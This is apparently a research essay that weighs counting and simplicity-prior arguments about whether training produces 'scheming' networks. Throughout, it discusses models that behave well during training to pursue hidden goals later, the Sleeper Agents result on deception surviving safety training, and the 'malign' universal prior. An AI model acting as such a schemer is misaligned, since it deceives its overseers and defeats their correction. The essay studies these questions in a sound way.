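The example shows that a goal's content doesn't determine how a system behaves, but it doesn't show that networks lack goals. One commenter replied that evolution shaped whole organisms, and they still developed distinct parts. Another commenter, Carlsmith, gave the example of someone who buys a flight to New York because they want to go there. The goal explains the purchase in an ordinary way, and a network might have goals in the same sense.

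Universality can't yet justify the argument. Physicists trust the fluid model because it reproduces how real fluids flow, and they can also explain why the molecular details don't matter. No comparable result shows that gradient descent and random sampling from a simplicity prior lead to the same kinds of goals. If the argument can't be justified piece by piece, it has to be judged as a whole, by whether the idealized model describes real networks accurately.

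### Whether program priors apply to networks at all

Belrose doubts that conclusions about Solomonoff induction transfer to gradient descent at all. A network's structure doesn't change during training, so it has the same number of weights and does the same amount of arithmetic for each input whether or not it is a schemer. Deep learning therefore doesn't search over programs of different lengths or speeds. On this view, a simplicity prior, which penalizes length, and a speed prior, which penalizes running time, have no differences to penalize.

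Hubinger answered that it is trivially easy to restrict the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. A small example shows how this could work. Suppose every program is exactly 1,000 bits long and all of them are equally likely. One rule needs 100 bits, and the other 900 bits have no effect, so 2^900 different programs follow that rule. A second rule needs 110 bits and leaves 890 free, so 2^890 programs follow it. The shorter rule is therefore

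2^900 / 2^890 = 2^10 = 1,024

times as likely as the other, exactly as in the simplicity prior. Nothing in the setup penalized length. Simple rules win because they leave more bits free.

So a fixed size doesn't rule out a simplicity bias. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* uses similar reasoning to explain why networks generalize, provided they can passably imitate a general-purpose computer with limited computing power. *Deep learning as program synthesis* goes further and hypothesizes that deep learning works because it performs a practical search for simple algorithms that explain the data.

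But the example treats a network's weights like bits in a program, where some bits determine the output and the rest have no effect. Real weights are continuous, and many of them affect the output slightly. The equivalent of free bits is the amount by which the weights can change without changing what the network does. Whether programs with short descriptions leave the most freedom is an empirical question about networks. Belrose agrees that networks favour simple functions in some sense, but "would be shocked" if that sense had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Belrose proposes starting instead from the functions that a network computes when its weights are random.

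Hubinger wrote that he would be happy to count over the actual weights of networks, but he thinks we don't yet understand them well enough to do it. The two sides therefore agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Hubinger thinks reasoning about inductive bias is risky with mathematics and even riskier without it. The other side replied that an obviously incorrect formalism is much worse than none.

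I think the objection about fixed size fails, but Belrose's broader complaint still holds. Hubinger has shown that a simplicity prior could describe a system of fixed size, but his argument only works if it describes the systems engineers train.

The simplicity prior ignores how much computation a solution needs, but a real network can do only so much. It does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, so extra reasoning carries no penalty as long as it fits. The number of layers limits how many steps the network can take in sequence, although language models can get around this limit by writing out their reasoning. Some solutions that the simplicity prior allows could not possibly fit, but a schemer might need only a few extra steps, which could easily fit.

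### A conclusion that depends on free computation

The clearest case is the claim that the universal prior is "malign". The universal prior is Solomonoff's weighting of all programs by their length, and the claim comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone uses Solomonoff's predictor to make important decisions.
2. Some of the programs it considers simulate an entire universe. Such a program can be short, because it has to contain only the laws of physics, a starting state and an instruction about where to read off the predictions.
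3. Over billions of simulated years, civilizations develop in some of these universes. Their members work out that predictors of this kind might exist, and that they themselves might be inside one of the programs.
4. They arrange for correct predictions to appear in the place where the program reads its output, so the data never rule their program out. At a decisive moment they switch to a false prediction that serves their own purposes.
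5. An honest program might have to describe both our universe and the exact place in it where the data come from, which could take many bits. The simulated civilizations can concentrate on the data that somebody is likely to use for an important decision. Their programs might therefore have as much weight as the honest one, or more.

Step 2 follows from the definition of the prior, even though it sounds like science fiction. The civilization appears because the program runs for long enough, not because the program contains a description of it. This model doesn't penalize long running times.

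The argument changes completely if programs are penalized for running time. Suppose a program's probability halves each time its running time doubles. A simulation that takes 10^120 steps would then be about 2^400 times less likely than before. A direct simulation of our own universe would also become much less likely, so fast programs that capture patterns in the data without simulating anything would have the advantage. A fixed limit on running time would rule out the civilizations entirely. A network with a trillion weights does roughly two trillion multiplications and additions for each word it produces, far too few to simulate the history of a universe.

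Another reply keeps the assumption of unlimited computation. Solomonoff's predictor can make only a limited number of mistakes, and the simulated civilizations lose influence each time they cause one, so with enough data their influence should run out. But the limit might be large, nobody can calculate how much data would be enough, and a single mistake at the wrong moment might do a lot of damage.

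In the comment thread under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose granted that the universal prior might be malign and might even lead to scheming, but took this to show that it doesn't model real machine learning at all. I don't think it shows quite that much. A model of a frictionless plane wrongly predicts that a block will slide down a gentle slope where friction would hold it, but we can still trust the model's prediction that a sliding block's mass doesn't affect its acceleration. The malign prior shows that we can't trust the idealized model when a conclusion requires a vast amount of computation. Hubinger's schemer has to work out only that behaving well now will help it later. Assuming unlimited computation might make little difference to that conclusion, though someone would have to show that.

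### What the model is good enough for

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that we should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is accurate in general. A climate model might be good enough to estimate how much the planet will warm but useless for predicting the rainfall in one valley.

Someone might argue that scheming is possible, that some feature of training makes it more likely, or that it has a certain probability. These claims need very different amounts of support.

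Showing that scheming is possible requires the fewest assumptions. We need only assume that several goals would lead to the same behaviour in training, and that a network could work out for itself why it should behave well. Mäki calls models that show how something could happen "how-possibly" models. This argument doesn't use the halving rule, so it would still hold if the rule failed. Experiments can also help show that scheming is possible. Hubinger cited *Sleeper Agents*, in which he and his colleagues deliberately trained language models to hide bad behaviour and found that safety training failed to remove it from the larger ones. A critic replied that because they had put the behaviour there on purpose, the result is very little evidence about whether it would arise by itself. Both points seem right to me, because the experiment shows that a real network can contain deceptive reasoning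 and keep it through safety training, but not how often ordinary training would put it there.

A claim about direction, such as the claim that a more complex objective makes scheming more likely, requires more to be true. Real training must favour shorter goals at least a little, a pointer to the objective must get longer as the objective gets more complex, and nothing else can change in a way that makes scheming less likely. Belrose and Pope suggest a pressure against scheming. Scheming seems to require chains of if-then reasoning, and they think these are hard to fit into deep networks, which behave like collections of shallower ones. This pressure and the preference for shorter goals could both exist, because they concern different features of a network.

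To estimate the probability of scheming, we would need to know how strongly training favours each bit, how long the competing goals are and what other kinds of network might come out. Nobody knows any of these, so we have little reason to trust the formula's near-certainty that training produces schemers. Belrose and Pope's 0.1% estimate has a similar problem. Reasons why training might work against scheming don't justify a number that small unless we know how strong those reasons are.

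For the claim that training favours schemers over aligned networks, the false assumptions sort as follows.

| Assumption | Kind | What would show it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Training draws at random from a prior | Core mechanism, so it has to be roughly true | Gradient descent and random sampling produce the same kinds of goals about equally often |
| Each extra bit of description halves a network's chances | Core mechanism, but the exact rate matters only for probabilities | Real training favours goals with shorter descriptions, even if only slightly |
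| Computation costs nothing | Possibly negligible for a schemer's reasoning, but not for simulated civilizations | The extra reasoning fits easily into the network and doesn't hurt its performance |
| Training reaches a perfect fit and full understanding | Applies only where training is extremely thorough | The same kinds of goals remain favoured when training stops earlier |
| The data are fixed in advance | Applies to learning from fixed text, and would have to be negligible in reinforcement learning | Letting the network's actions affect its data leaves the ranking unchanged |
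| The world model and optimizer are equally long in every network | Negligible, if the differences are small | Any extra machinery for scheming takes fewer bits than the simpler goal saves |
| A network's goal is a separable part | Convenient for analysis, but too central to correct separately | Researchers can find the goal inside a trained network and replace it, and the network pursues the new goal with the same skill |

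## Trying the model on questions whose answers are known

Most of the evidence that would settle whether those assumptions are true doesn't exist yet. A much easier test is to apply the same reasoning to a question about networks that experiments have already answered. If it would have given a badly wrong answer there, we need a special reason to trust it about scheming, where nobody can check the answer yet.

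### A counting argument for memorization

Belrose and Pope built their critique around a test of this kind. They took the strict counting argument and replaced schemers with networks that memorize their training data:

1. To generalize, a network has to compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that memorizes can give any answers at all on inputs it hasn't seen.
3. So more networks memorize than generalize.
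4. So training will probably produce a network that memorizes.

The example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right, so the training data barely reduce the exponent. Real networks trained on this task do generalize, but a function drawn at random from the remaining ones would get only about 5,000 of the other 100 million problems right. Its chance of getting more than half right is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

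The parody also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions and most of the additional ones are useless. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, if engineers adjust the starting weights and the training step size to the width. The mistaken prediction was understandable, because before deep learning people commonly assumed that a model with more adjustable numbers than data points was bound to memorize. A popular textbook from 2006 taught this using polynomials.

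### Bad solutions exist, but training rarely finds them

Equal counting would survive this test if networks were unable to compute the bad functions in the first place. Two experiments rule that out.

Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. The same networks, with the same training settings, learned the random labels perfectly. On new images they were wrong 90% of the time, no better than guessing. So these networks can memorize a training set's labels, yet they generalize well when the labels are real.

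This leaves open whether a network can fit the real labels and still fail on new images. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, searched for such networks by "poisoning" the loss. They added a second term that falls when the network gives wrong answers on a separate set of images, so training pushed the network to be right on the training set and wrong elsewhere. On photographs of house numbers, the normal and poisoned networks both got 100% of the training images right, but the normal one got 97.1% of new images right and the poisoned one 28.2%. In a smaller problem, they started the poisoned training from points along the path of an ordinary run and found a bad solution near every one.

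Huang and colleagues explain the difference by volume. Each solution is surrounded by a region of weight settings with low loss, and the regions around good solutions are wider. With many weights, a small difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of one they trained on CIFAR-10, a region 1% narrower in every direction has about 10^1,177 times less volume, so a random search would practically never land in it. A later study, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), supports this explanation. It reports that adding mislabelled examples equal to only 3% of the training set led to solutions with noticeably less volume, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10 when only a small number were added.

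A model can have many parameters and still lack this advantage. Huang and colleagues also trained a linear model with slightly more parameters than the network. It too fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, but it classified only 49% of new images correctly, compared with the network's 92%. The advantage also depends on the starting weights. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes starting weights from which ordinary SGD, with no poisoning, reaches a solution that generalizes badly. The experimenters could construct these weights without knowing the true labels. But from the usual random starting weights, training avoids bad solutions reliably enough that counting every function equally fails as a model of training.

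### What to count

Inferring "training will probably produce this property" from "more networks have this property" relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely unless we have a reason to favour some. Belrose and Pope point out that the principle works for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each side equally often.

In general the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. How likely is it that the next cube has sides of half a metre or less? The answer is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/8 if all volumes are, because a half-metre cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-metre cube. If we know nothing else about the factory, we have no reason to choose one assumption over the other.

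With networks we could count functions, settings of the weights, programs or goals. Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said his own arguments had always been about the different ways of implementing a function. A critic thought this conflicted with his talk, which treated the huge number of weight settings that produce the same network as essentially one way to be Jesus. Belrose went further and rejected applying the principle of indifference to anything. Belrose's own proposal starts from networks with random weights and doesn't need the principle, because engineers know the distribution the weights come from.

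As a compromise, the philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying indifference only to whatever explains the rest. If the factory's workers set a length and the volume follows from it, we should spread our uncertainty over lengths. This might save the counting argument for scheming and still reject the parody. If a network's goal explains its behaviour, we can count goals but not behaviours, and the parody counts behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that behaviour is more fundamental than goals, because a network learns many habits that suit different situations and "goal" is a word people use to summarize them. Huemer's rule therefore helps only someone who already accepts that a network's goal is a distinct part of it, which we found in the previous section to be one of the argument's most doubtful assumptions.

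Carlsmith thinks the critics of indifference reject too much. Suppose that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else. Most of us would put the chance that a particular resident is the murderer at about one in a thousand, although nobody designed the town to behave like a die. The critics need to explain why that estimate seems right, and why similar reasoning shouldn't give scheming a substantial probability.

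He also doubts that we can learn much about scheming from the memorization case. He grants that his hazy counting argument would have given memorization a substantial probability, but he thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone had done the experiments. Suppose that the town in his restaurant example also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing. We were wrong to expect him to see a film, but we have learned little about where he ate. We would learn more if one preference explained both choices. So the critics need to identify what training favours in networks that generalize, then show that schemers lack it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but Hubinger believes that schemers have it.

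This seems a fair defence of taking scheming seriously, but it doesn't justify drawing confident conclusions from counting. In the addition example, equal counting implied that generalization was extraordinarily unlikely, yet the network generalized.

### Weighting by simplicity

The simplicity prior does much better on the same problem. A program that memorizes has to contain the answers to the 992 training problems. Specifying one of the 19,999 possible sums takes about 14.3 bits, so the answers alone take about 14,200 bits. A program that adds is far shorter. If it takes 500 bits, the prior makes it about 2^13,700 times as likely as a program that stores the answers and returns zero for everything else.

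The number of ways to memorize doesn't change this. Filling in the remaining answers arbitrarily takes about 1.4 billion bits, so there are about 2^1,400,000,000 ways to do it, but those extra bits cut each program's weight by the same factor. The two cancel, as they did with the 2^400 possible goals of a schemer. Storing the 992 answers still lowers the combined weight of all the memorizing programs.

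Hubinger made the same argument using points on a straight line. Many programs memorize the points, but the programs that draw the line outnumber them once we count all the versions with unused bits.

The prior also gives the right prediction for random labels. The shortest program that produces them is essentially a list, so the model predicts that the network will memorize them and guess on new images. The model also predicts memorization for very small training sets. If a program for addition takes 500 bits, an invented figure, storing the answers would take fewer bits for up to about 35 problems.

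Belrose and Pope also offer a parody of the simplicity argument. In the parody, a network that memorizes can do something trivial on unseen inputs, such as always giving the same answer, which is simpler than adding. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function doesn't seem simple. The figures above support him, because a constant answer takes almost no bits to describe, but the 992 exceptions to it took 14,200.

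However, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out a limit of this kind of explanation by comparing it with the older theory of machine learning. A theorem in that theory guarantees that if the set of functions a method can produce is limited enough, performance on the training data is a reliable guide to performance on new data, whether or not the world is simple. The random-label experiment shows that ordinary networks aren't limited in this way, so researchers have turned to the simplicity of the individual function that training produces. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this simplicity to success on new data, and they argue that the familiar word "simplicity" makes the lack of one easy to overlook.

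Part of their reason is that description length depends on the language. In a language where addition took 20,000 bits and the stored answers took 14,200, the same formula would predict memorization. Similarly, Solomonoff's guarantee of few mistakes is useful only when the source of the data has a short program in the chosen language. The simplicity prior passes the addition test because we assumed, reasonably, that addition has a short description in any language we would choose. It is much less clear that we can assume the same about "whatever these people want".

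### What this does for the argument about scheming

The parody doesn't refute the simplicity version of Hubinger's argument. A memorizing network has to store each training answer, but a schemer works out the right behaviour as it goes, so it needs no extra storage as the training set grows. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that someone can therefore consistently expect networks both to generalize and to scheme.

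This removes an objection but adds little support. A schemer and an aligned network would both do well on new examples similar to the training data, so we can't use the fact that networks generalize to determine which of them training favours.

The video game agent that went right instead of collecting the gold coin comes closer, because it learned something like a goal. Another commenter noted that the problem went away when the experimenters randomized the coin's position in a couple of percent of the training levels. A huge number of strange goals would have fit those levels too, but the agent learned the intended one. This counts against the crude claim that we should expect a wrong goal because so many goals would do well in training.

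Byrnes replied that scheming was far beyond such agents. They couldn't reason that collecting coins now would help them get something else later, so only goals closely tied to coins would have worked. Many more goals would work for a network that understands its situation. Byrnes may be right, but then the successes of small networks are little evidence for or against Hubinger's argument about the systems he is worried about.

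### A short rule that training struggles to find

The simplicity prior does badly on a different question, how hard it is for training to find a rule. In one example, a panel has 50 switches, three of which control a lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of those three are on, and the other 47 do nothing. A learner sees random settings of the switches and whether the lamp is on for each, and has to work out which three matter. Computer scientists call this learning a sparse parity.

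There are 19,600 ways to choose three switches from 50, so naming the right three takes about 14.3 bits. Each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. After 15 examples, an average of 0.6 wrong candidates remain, and after 20 only 0.02, so an ideal learner needs roughly 15 to 20 examples. (This assumes it knows that the rule is a parity of three switches. A learner that considered every possible program would need more, perhaps a few dozen.)

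The problem is harder for gradient descent because a nearly correct answer scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose switches 4, 17 and 32 matter, and the learner guesses 4, 17 and 33. Its predictions are right whenever switches 32 and 33 are in the same position, which is half the time. Predictions based on three wrong switches are also right half the time.

The statistical query model, which Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, use to analyse the problem, makes this precise. The learner never sees individual examples. It can ask for the average of any quantity over all possible examples, as long as the quantity stays between −1 and 1, but each reply may be off by up to some amount τ. Because different parities are uncorrelated, each reply can carry information about only around 1/τ² of the candidates. To find k relevant switches among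 n, a learner that makes T queries therefore needs

T/τ² ≥ c·n^k

where c doesn't depend on n. Gradient descent is essentially a learner of this kind, because each step uses an average over examples that is only roughly accurate. The table shows how the two kinds of learner compare with 50 switches, if replies may be off by 0.1 and each query therefore tests about 100 candidates. The last column ignores constant factors.

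| Relevant switches | Candidates | Bits to name the right one | Examples for an ideal learner | Queries with noisy averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 14.3 | 15–20 | 200 |
| 5 | 2.1 million | 21.0 | 22–27 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 33.3 | 34–39 | 100 million |
| 20 | 47 trillion | 45.4 | 46–51 | 470 billion |

Increasing the number of relevant switches from 3 to 20 adds only 31 bits to the description. An ideal learner needs about 31 more examples, but a learner that relies on noisy averages needs over two billion times as much work.

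The bound doesn't cover every method. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, can treat each example as an equation and find the relevant switches quickly, as long as no example contains an error. Barak and colleagues also note that gradient descent can learn parities given accurate enough averages and a network designed for the task, both of which ordinary training lacks.

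In their experiments, they used ordinary training on many kinds of small network to learn parities with up to 30 inputs, four of them relevant. Almost every kind could solve them. The number of steps grew roughly in line with the theory, as a power of the number of inputs, with an exponent that increases with the number of relevant inputs. The error usually stayed near 50% for most of the training, then suddenly dropped.

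The networks were making progress that the error didn't reflect, rather than searching blindly until they got lucky. In a million repeated runs, none succeeded near the start, as some blind searches would. A half-trained neuron doesn't compute a parity, so its output can be very slightly correlated with the right answer, and training then pushes the weights on the relevant inputs slightly differently from the rest. In one case that Barak and colleagues analyse, the difference is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2,500 examples for three relevant switches out of 50, and about two million billion for ten.

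The idealized model is partly right here. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on a small, fixed set of examples with a penalty on large weights, some first memorized the set and much later found the parity. So networks can sometimes learn a parity from far fewer than n^k examples if they train for long enough. But the simplicity prior doesn't predict how long that takes, and with 20 relevant switches it might take longer than anyone could run the training.

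### Rules that no fast learner can find

In a comment under *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman gives an even starker example, based on cryptography. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key. Its outputs follow completely from the program and the key, but nobody without the key can tell them from random answers in a reasonable amount of time. The argument goes like this:

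1. Choose a pseudorandom function that gives yes-or-no answers, with a 128-bit key. A large enough network could compute it with the key stored in its weights.
2. Bayesian sampling would find it from surprisingly few examples. Each example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so if we know everything but the key, about 140 examples are enough.
3. Suppose that gradient descent could also find it in a reasonable amount of time. The trained network would then predict new outputs better than chance.
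4. Nobody can predict truly random answers better than chance. So we could test whether any source was random by training a network on it and checking the predictions.
5. That would be a fast way to tell the function from a random one, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

The idealized learner avoids the contradiction only because the model assumes unlimited time, which lets the learner effectively consider all of the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible keys.

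Furman's argument covers more learners than the statistical-query bound does. It applies to every fast method, including those that look at individual examples, so no equivalent of Gaussian elimination could get around it. But it assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which most cryptographers believe and nobody has proved. The statistical-query bound is a theorem that needs no such assumption, though it covers only learners that work from noisy averages. The two results support each other because they reach the same conclusion about gradient descent and a flaw in one wouldn't affect the other.

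### How much a pass or a failure is worth

A failure shows where we shouldn't use a model. Equal counting over functions fails so badly on memorization that nobody should use it to predict what training will produce. The simplicity prior's failure is narrower. It shows that we can't assume training will find a solution just because it is short and fits the data, particularly when a mostly correct solution brings no benefit.

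Scheming may or may not be like this. If it lowers the loss only once a network has a long-term goal, understands the training process and can plan, gradient descent may have nothing to guide it there. But a network might learn to understand training and to plan because both are useful for other things, which would leave mainly the goal to find. A pointer to what the designers want may also be hard to reach in small steps. We can't tell from the parity results whether schemers or aligned networks would be harder for gradient descent to find, but the results do show that comparing description lengths can't settle the question.

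Correctly predicting that networks generalize is weaker evidence for a model than it might appear, because everyone already knew that they do. Hubinger said that predicting generalization is perhaps the most basic thing a formal model of networks should get right, and that a model which predicts memorization is clearly a bad one. It is sensible to discard models on this basis, but if we keep only those that predict generalization, our favourite model's prediction of it is no further evidence in its favour.

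Other models also pass this test. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss proposals that training favours functions with small weights or smooth functions, and Huang and colleagues propose that it favours solutions that occupy a large volume. These are all proposed explanations of the same known fact, but they could imply different conclusions about schemers.

People can also easily stretch the idea of simplicity to fit any result. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that larger networks must be closer to a simplicity prior because they generalize better. If smaller networks had generalized better, the same reasoning would have implied that they were closer to the prior.

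A more demanding test would be to predict, before the experiment, a result on which rival models disagree. For example, suppose the lamp comes on when at least two of the three relevant switches are on, instead of an odd number. This rule is about as short as the parity, so the simplicity prior predicts that both need about the same number of examples. But each relevant switch now matches the lamp 75% of the time, which gives gradient descent a clear signal, so the statistical-query bound suggests that training will find this rule much faster than the parity as the number of relevant switches grows. The equivalent for goals would be to choose two that fit the training data equally well, predict which one a network will learn, and then test the network where the two lead to different behaviour.

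## Replacing random sampling with gradient descent

Hubinger's argument models training as drawing random weights repeatedly until a network fits the data. Real training starts from one random network and changes it a little at a time. Random sampling is part of the argument's core mechanism, so it has to be a roughly accurate model of training. We can check this by de-idealization, which means replacing a false assumption with a more realistic one and seeing whether the conclusion still holds.

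### Adding the complications back

The philosopher Ernan McMullin described this procedure in 1985, using Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. In Bohr's model, an electron orbits a nucleus that never moves. The electron follows Newton's mechanics and doesn't radiate energy while it stays in its orbit. Its energy in orbit number n, in electronvolts, is

E = −13.6 / n²

Physicists then corrected the false assumptions one by one. A real nucleus moves slightly, because it is only 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, and allowing for this changes every energy by about 0.05%. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. The electron in the lowest orbit moves at 1/137 of the speed of light, so this correction changes its energy by only about 0.001%, but it explained why some of hydrogen's spectral lines are split in two. The first correction shrinks smoothly to zero as the nucleus gets heavier,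 and the second does so as the electron gets slower, so Bohr's success didn't depend on ignoring them.

Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, also describe how Schrödinger's quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's model in the 1920s, after physicists kept finding discrepancies that no refinement removed. Bohr's model was wrong about what electrons do, even though some of its assumptions had passed the test.

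The philosopher John Earman turned the procedure into a rule that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealizations. If schemers lost their advantage when gradient descent replaced random sampling, the advantage would have been only a product of the sampling.

Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that scientists can't simply reverse a model's idealizations, because they rarely build a model by simplifying a full description of the world. More often they start with something simple, so there is no list of removed details to put back. This is true of neural networks, since nobody has ever had a full theory of training to simplify.

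Luo and Chua accept this but think it rules out only an extreme version of de-idealization, one that has to end with a complete description. A model earns some trust if it comes close to something more realistic, even if that is idealized too. They distinguish three ways of showing this:

- Within a model, we vary a number that the idealization had set to zero or infinity, as with the forces between gas molecules in the earlier example.
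- Between models, we look for the same feature in a model built on different assumptions. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that the singularity at the centre came from that assumption. Later theorems derived singularities without it.
- By measurement, we refine the model repeatedly and watch whether its predictions approach the data. Newton's theory at first gave only half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit rotates. Alexis Clairaut carried the same calculation one step further and the gap closed.

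The first way is available for training, up to a point. Suppose we add random noise to each step of gradient descent:

new w = w − η∇L(w) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η for the step size, ξ for random noise and T for a "temperature" that sets the noise strength. If the steps are tiny and training goes on long enough, the chance of the network having weights w becomes proportional to e^(−L(w)/T), wherever training started. With a suitable penalty on the weights, the chance is instead proportional to the prior probability of w multiplied by e^(−L(w)/T). At a low temperature, nearly all the probability is on weights that fit the data well, which is close to Bayesian sampling.

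So there is a version of gradient descent whose final outcome doesn't depend on the route it took. Mingard and colleagues discuss this connection but warn against relying on it. The noise in ordinary SGD comes from the random choice of training examples and is stronger in some directions than in others, so the result doesn't hold exactly. Reaching the final distribution might also take far longer than anyone would train. For the snowboarder, we could measure the friction and put it in the formula. Here we know roughly what the missing terms are, but not how much they change the outcome, so someone had to measure their effect.

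### How often each method finds the same function

Mingard and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2020, in the study that Hubinger relies on. In their main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. A network's "function" was its list of answers on 100 other images. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, such lists. To estimate how likely SGD is to produce each one, they did the following:

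1. Draw random starting weights.
2. Train until the network gets every training image right, and discard the run if it never does.
3. Record its answers on the 100 test images.
4. Repeat this a million times and count how often each list comes up.

A random network would practically never get 10,000 images right, so they couldn't estimate the Bayesian probabilities by drawing random weights. Instead they used a Gaussian process, a formula for the outputs of random networks that is exact only when the layers are infinitely wide. They combined this formula with the training data and drew a million lists of answers from the result.

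The two sets of probabilities were close. An average list has a probability of about 10^(−30), but the same few tens of lists accounted for 90% of the outcomes under both methods. For these lists, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar though often looser agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar signals, using several kinds of network and variants of SGD.

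The agreement broke down when they gave 20% of the training images random labels.

| | Correct labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 100 | 50 |
| Average error, gradient training | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Average error, Bayesian sampling | 1.61% | 5.8% |
| Share of gradient-trained networks whose function both methods found | 97.7% | 24.3% |
| Share of Bayesian samples whose function both methods found | 99.96% | 99.3% |

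With the random labels, gradient training still found nearly all the functions that Bayesian sampling favoured, but about three-quarters of its runs ended with a function that never appeared in the Bayesian samples.

Mingard and colleagues explain both results by how much weight space each function takes up. The Bayesian probability of a function is the share of weight space that produces it, while its probability under SGD depends on how many starting points lead to it. These quantities are different, but if one function takes up a billion times as much space as another, SGD will probably reach it from far more starting points. When the functions take up similar amounts of space, the details of SGD's path can affect which one it finds. With partly random labels, the differences in size were smaller, so the path mattered more.

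They compare this to the evolution of RNA molecules, which fold into shapes. Some shapes result from vastly more genetic sequences than others, and evolution tends to find those shapes first, even if others would work better. This explanation doesn't need the search to run forever, so it fits ordinary training better than the noise formula does.

For scheming, how much these errors matter depends on the size of the schemer's advantage. A factor of ten is equivalent to 3.3 bits of description length, which would make no difference if the schemer's advantage were 250 bits. In Carlsmith's example, a pointer that is 7 bits shorter gives the schemer an advantage of 128 to 1. An error of a factor of ten either way would put that anywhere from 13 to 1 to 1,280 to 1. If the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling is as large for goals as it was for the random labels, we couldn't even be sure which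 network training favours.

The obvious weakness of the study is that its Bayesian calculation assumes infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to reduce the problem, and a bad approximation would be unlikely to pick out the same few tens of functions as SGD from 10^30 by luck. But they also cite Florian Wenzel and colleagues, who used a different method to approximate the Bayesian result for networks of ordinary width and found larger differences from SGD. Mingard and colleagues also needed a second approximation for most of their experiments with the loss that engineers normally use for classification, and the agreement was looser there.

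The definition of a function is a bigger problem for the argument about scheming. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same answers on the 100 test images, whatever happened inside them. A schemer and an aligned network would give the same answers on any test that resembles training, so this method would group them together. Even an exact measurement of how often SGD produces that group would not show how many of its members are schemers.

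### Training without gradients

We can avoid the approximation by guessing the weights. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, kept the network if it labeled every training image correctly, and otherwise tried again. This is slow because a rule that chooses between two labels at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of labeling 16 images correctly, and a 1 in 4.3 billion chance for 32. So the paper used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes, and a small image-recognition network, LeNet, with more than 10,000 weights.

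The network was large enough to fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong, but the guessed networks were about as accurate as networks trained with SGD. For larger training sets, where guessing would take too long, Chiang and colleagues tried searches that need no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping the changes that helped. These also generalized about as well as SGD. Like Huang and colleagues, they attribute this to the larger volume of good solutions.

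However, they compared guessed and trained networks only within groups that had a similar loss after rescaling the weights. They concede in their slides that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. This may be a fair test of whether the slope of the loss has a special effect, but Hubinger's argument depends on which networks training produces, and those don't have the loss of a typical guess.

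Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found another problem. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for SGD. They produce large outputs, so once the network gets the training images right, its loss is tiny, the slope almost vanishes, and training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 using 16 images. With the large starting weights, SGD got 83.6% of new images right on average, and guessing weights got 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD got 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because scaling down all the weights in a layer doesn't change which answer this kind of network gives.

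So SGD made only about a fifth as many errors as guessing did. Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks SGD finds must be a small fraction of those that fit the data. They also started SGD from guessed networks that already got every training image right, and this improved almost all of them.

They then varied the width and depth of the networks. Widening them improved the ones trained with SGD but hardly affected the guessed ones. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse, and the trained ones either got worse too or stayed the same. With so few images, the effect of depth seems to come from the architecture and the benefit of width from SGD. Someone who reasoned only from random sampling would have missed the well-known fact that wider networks tend to generalize better.

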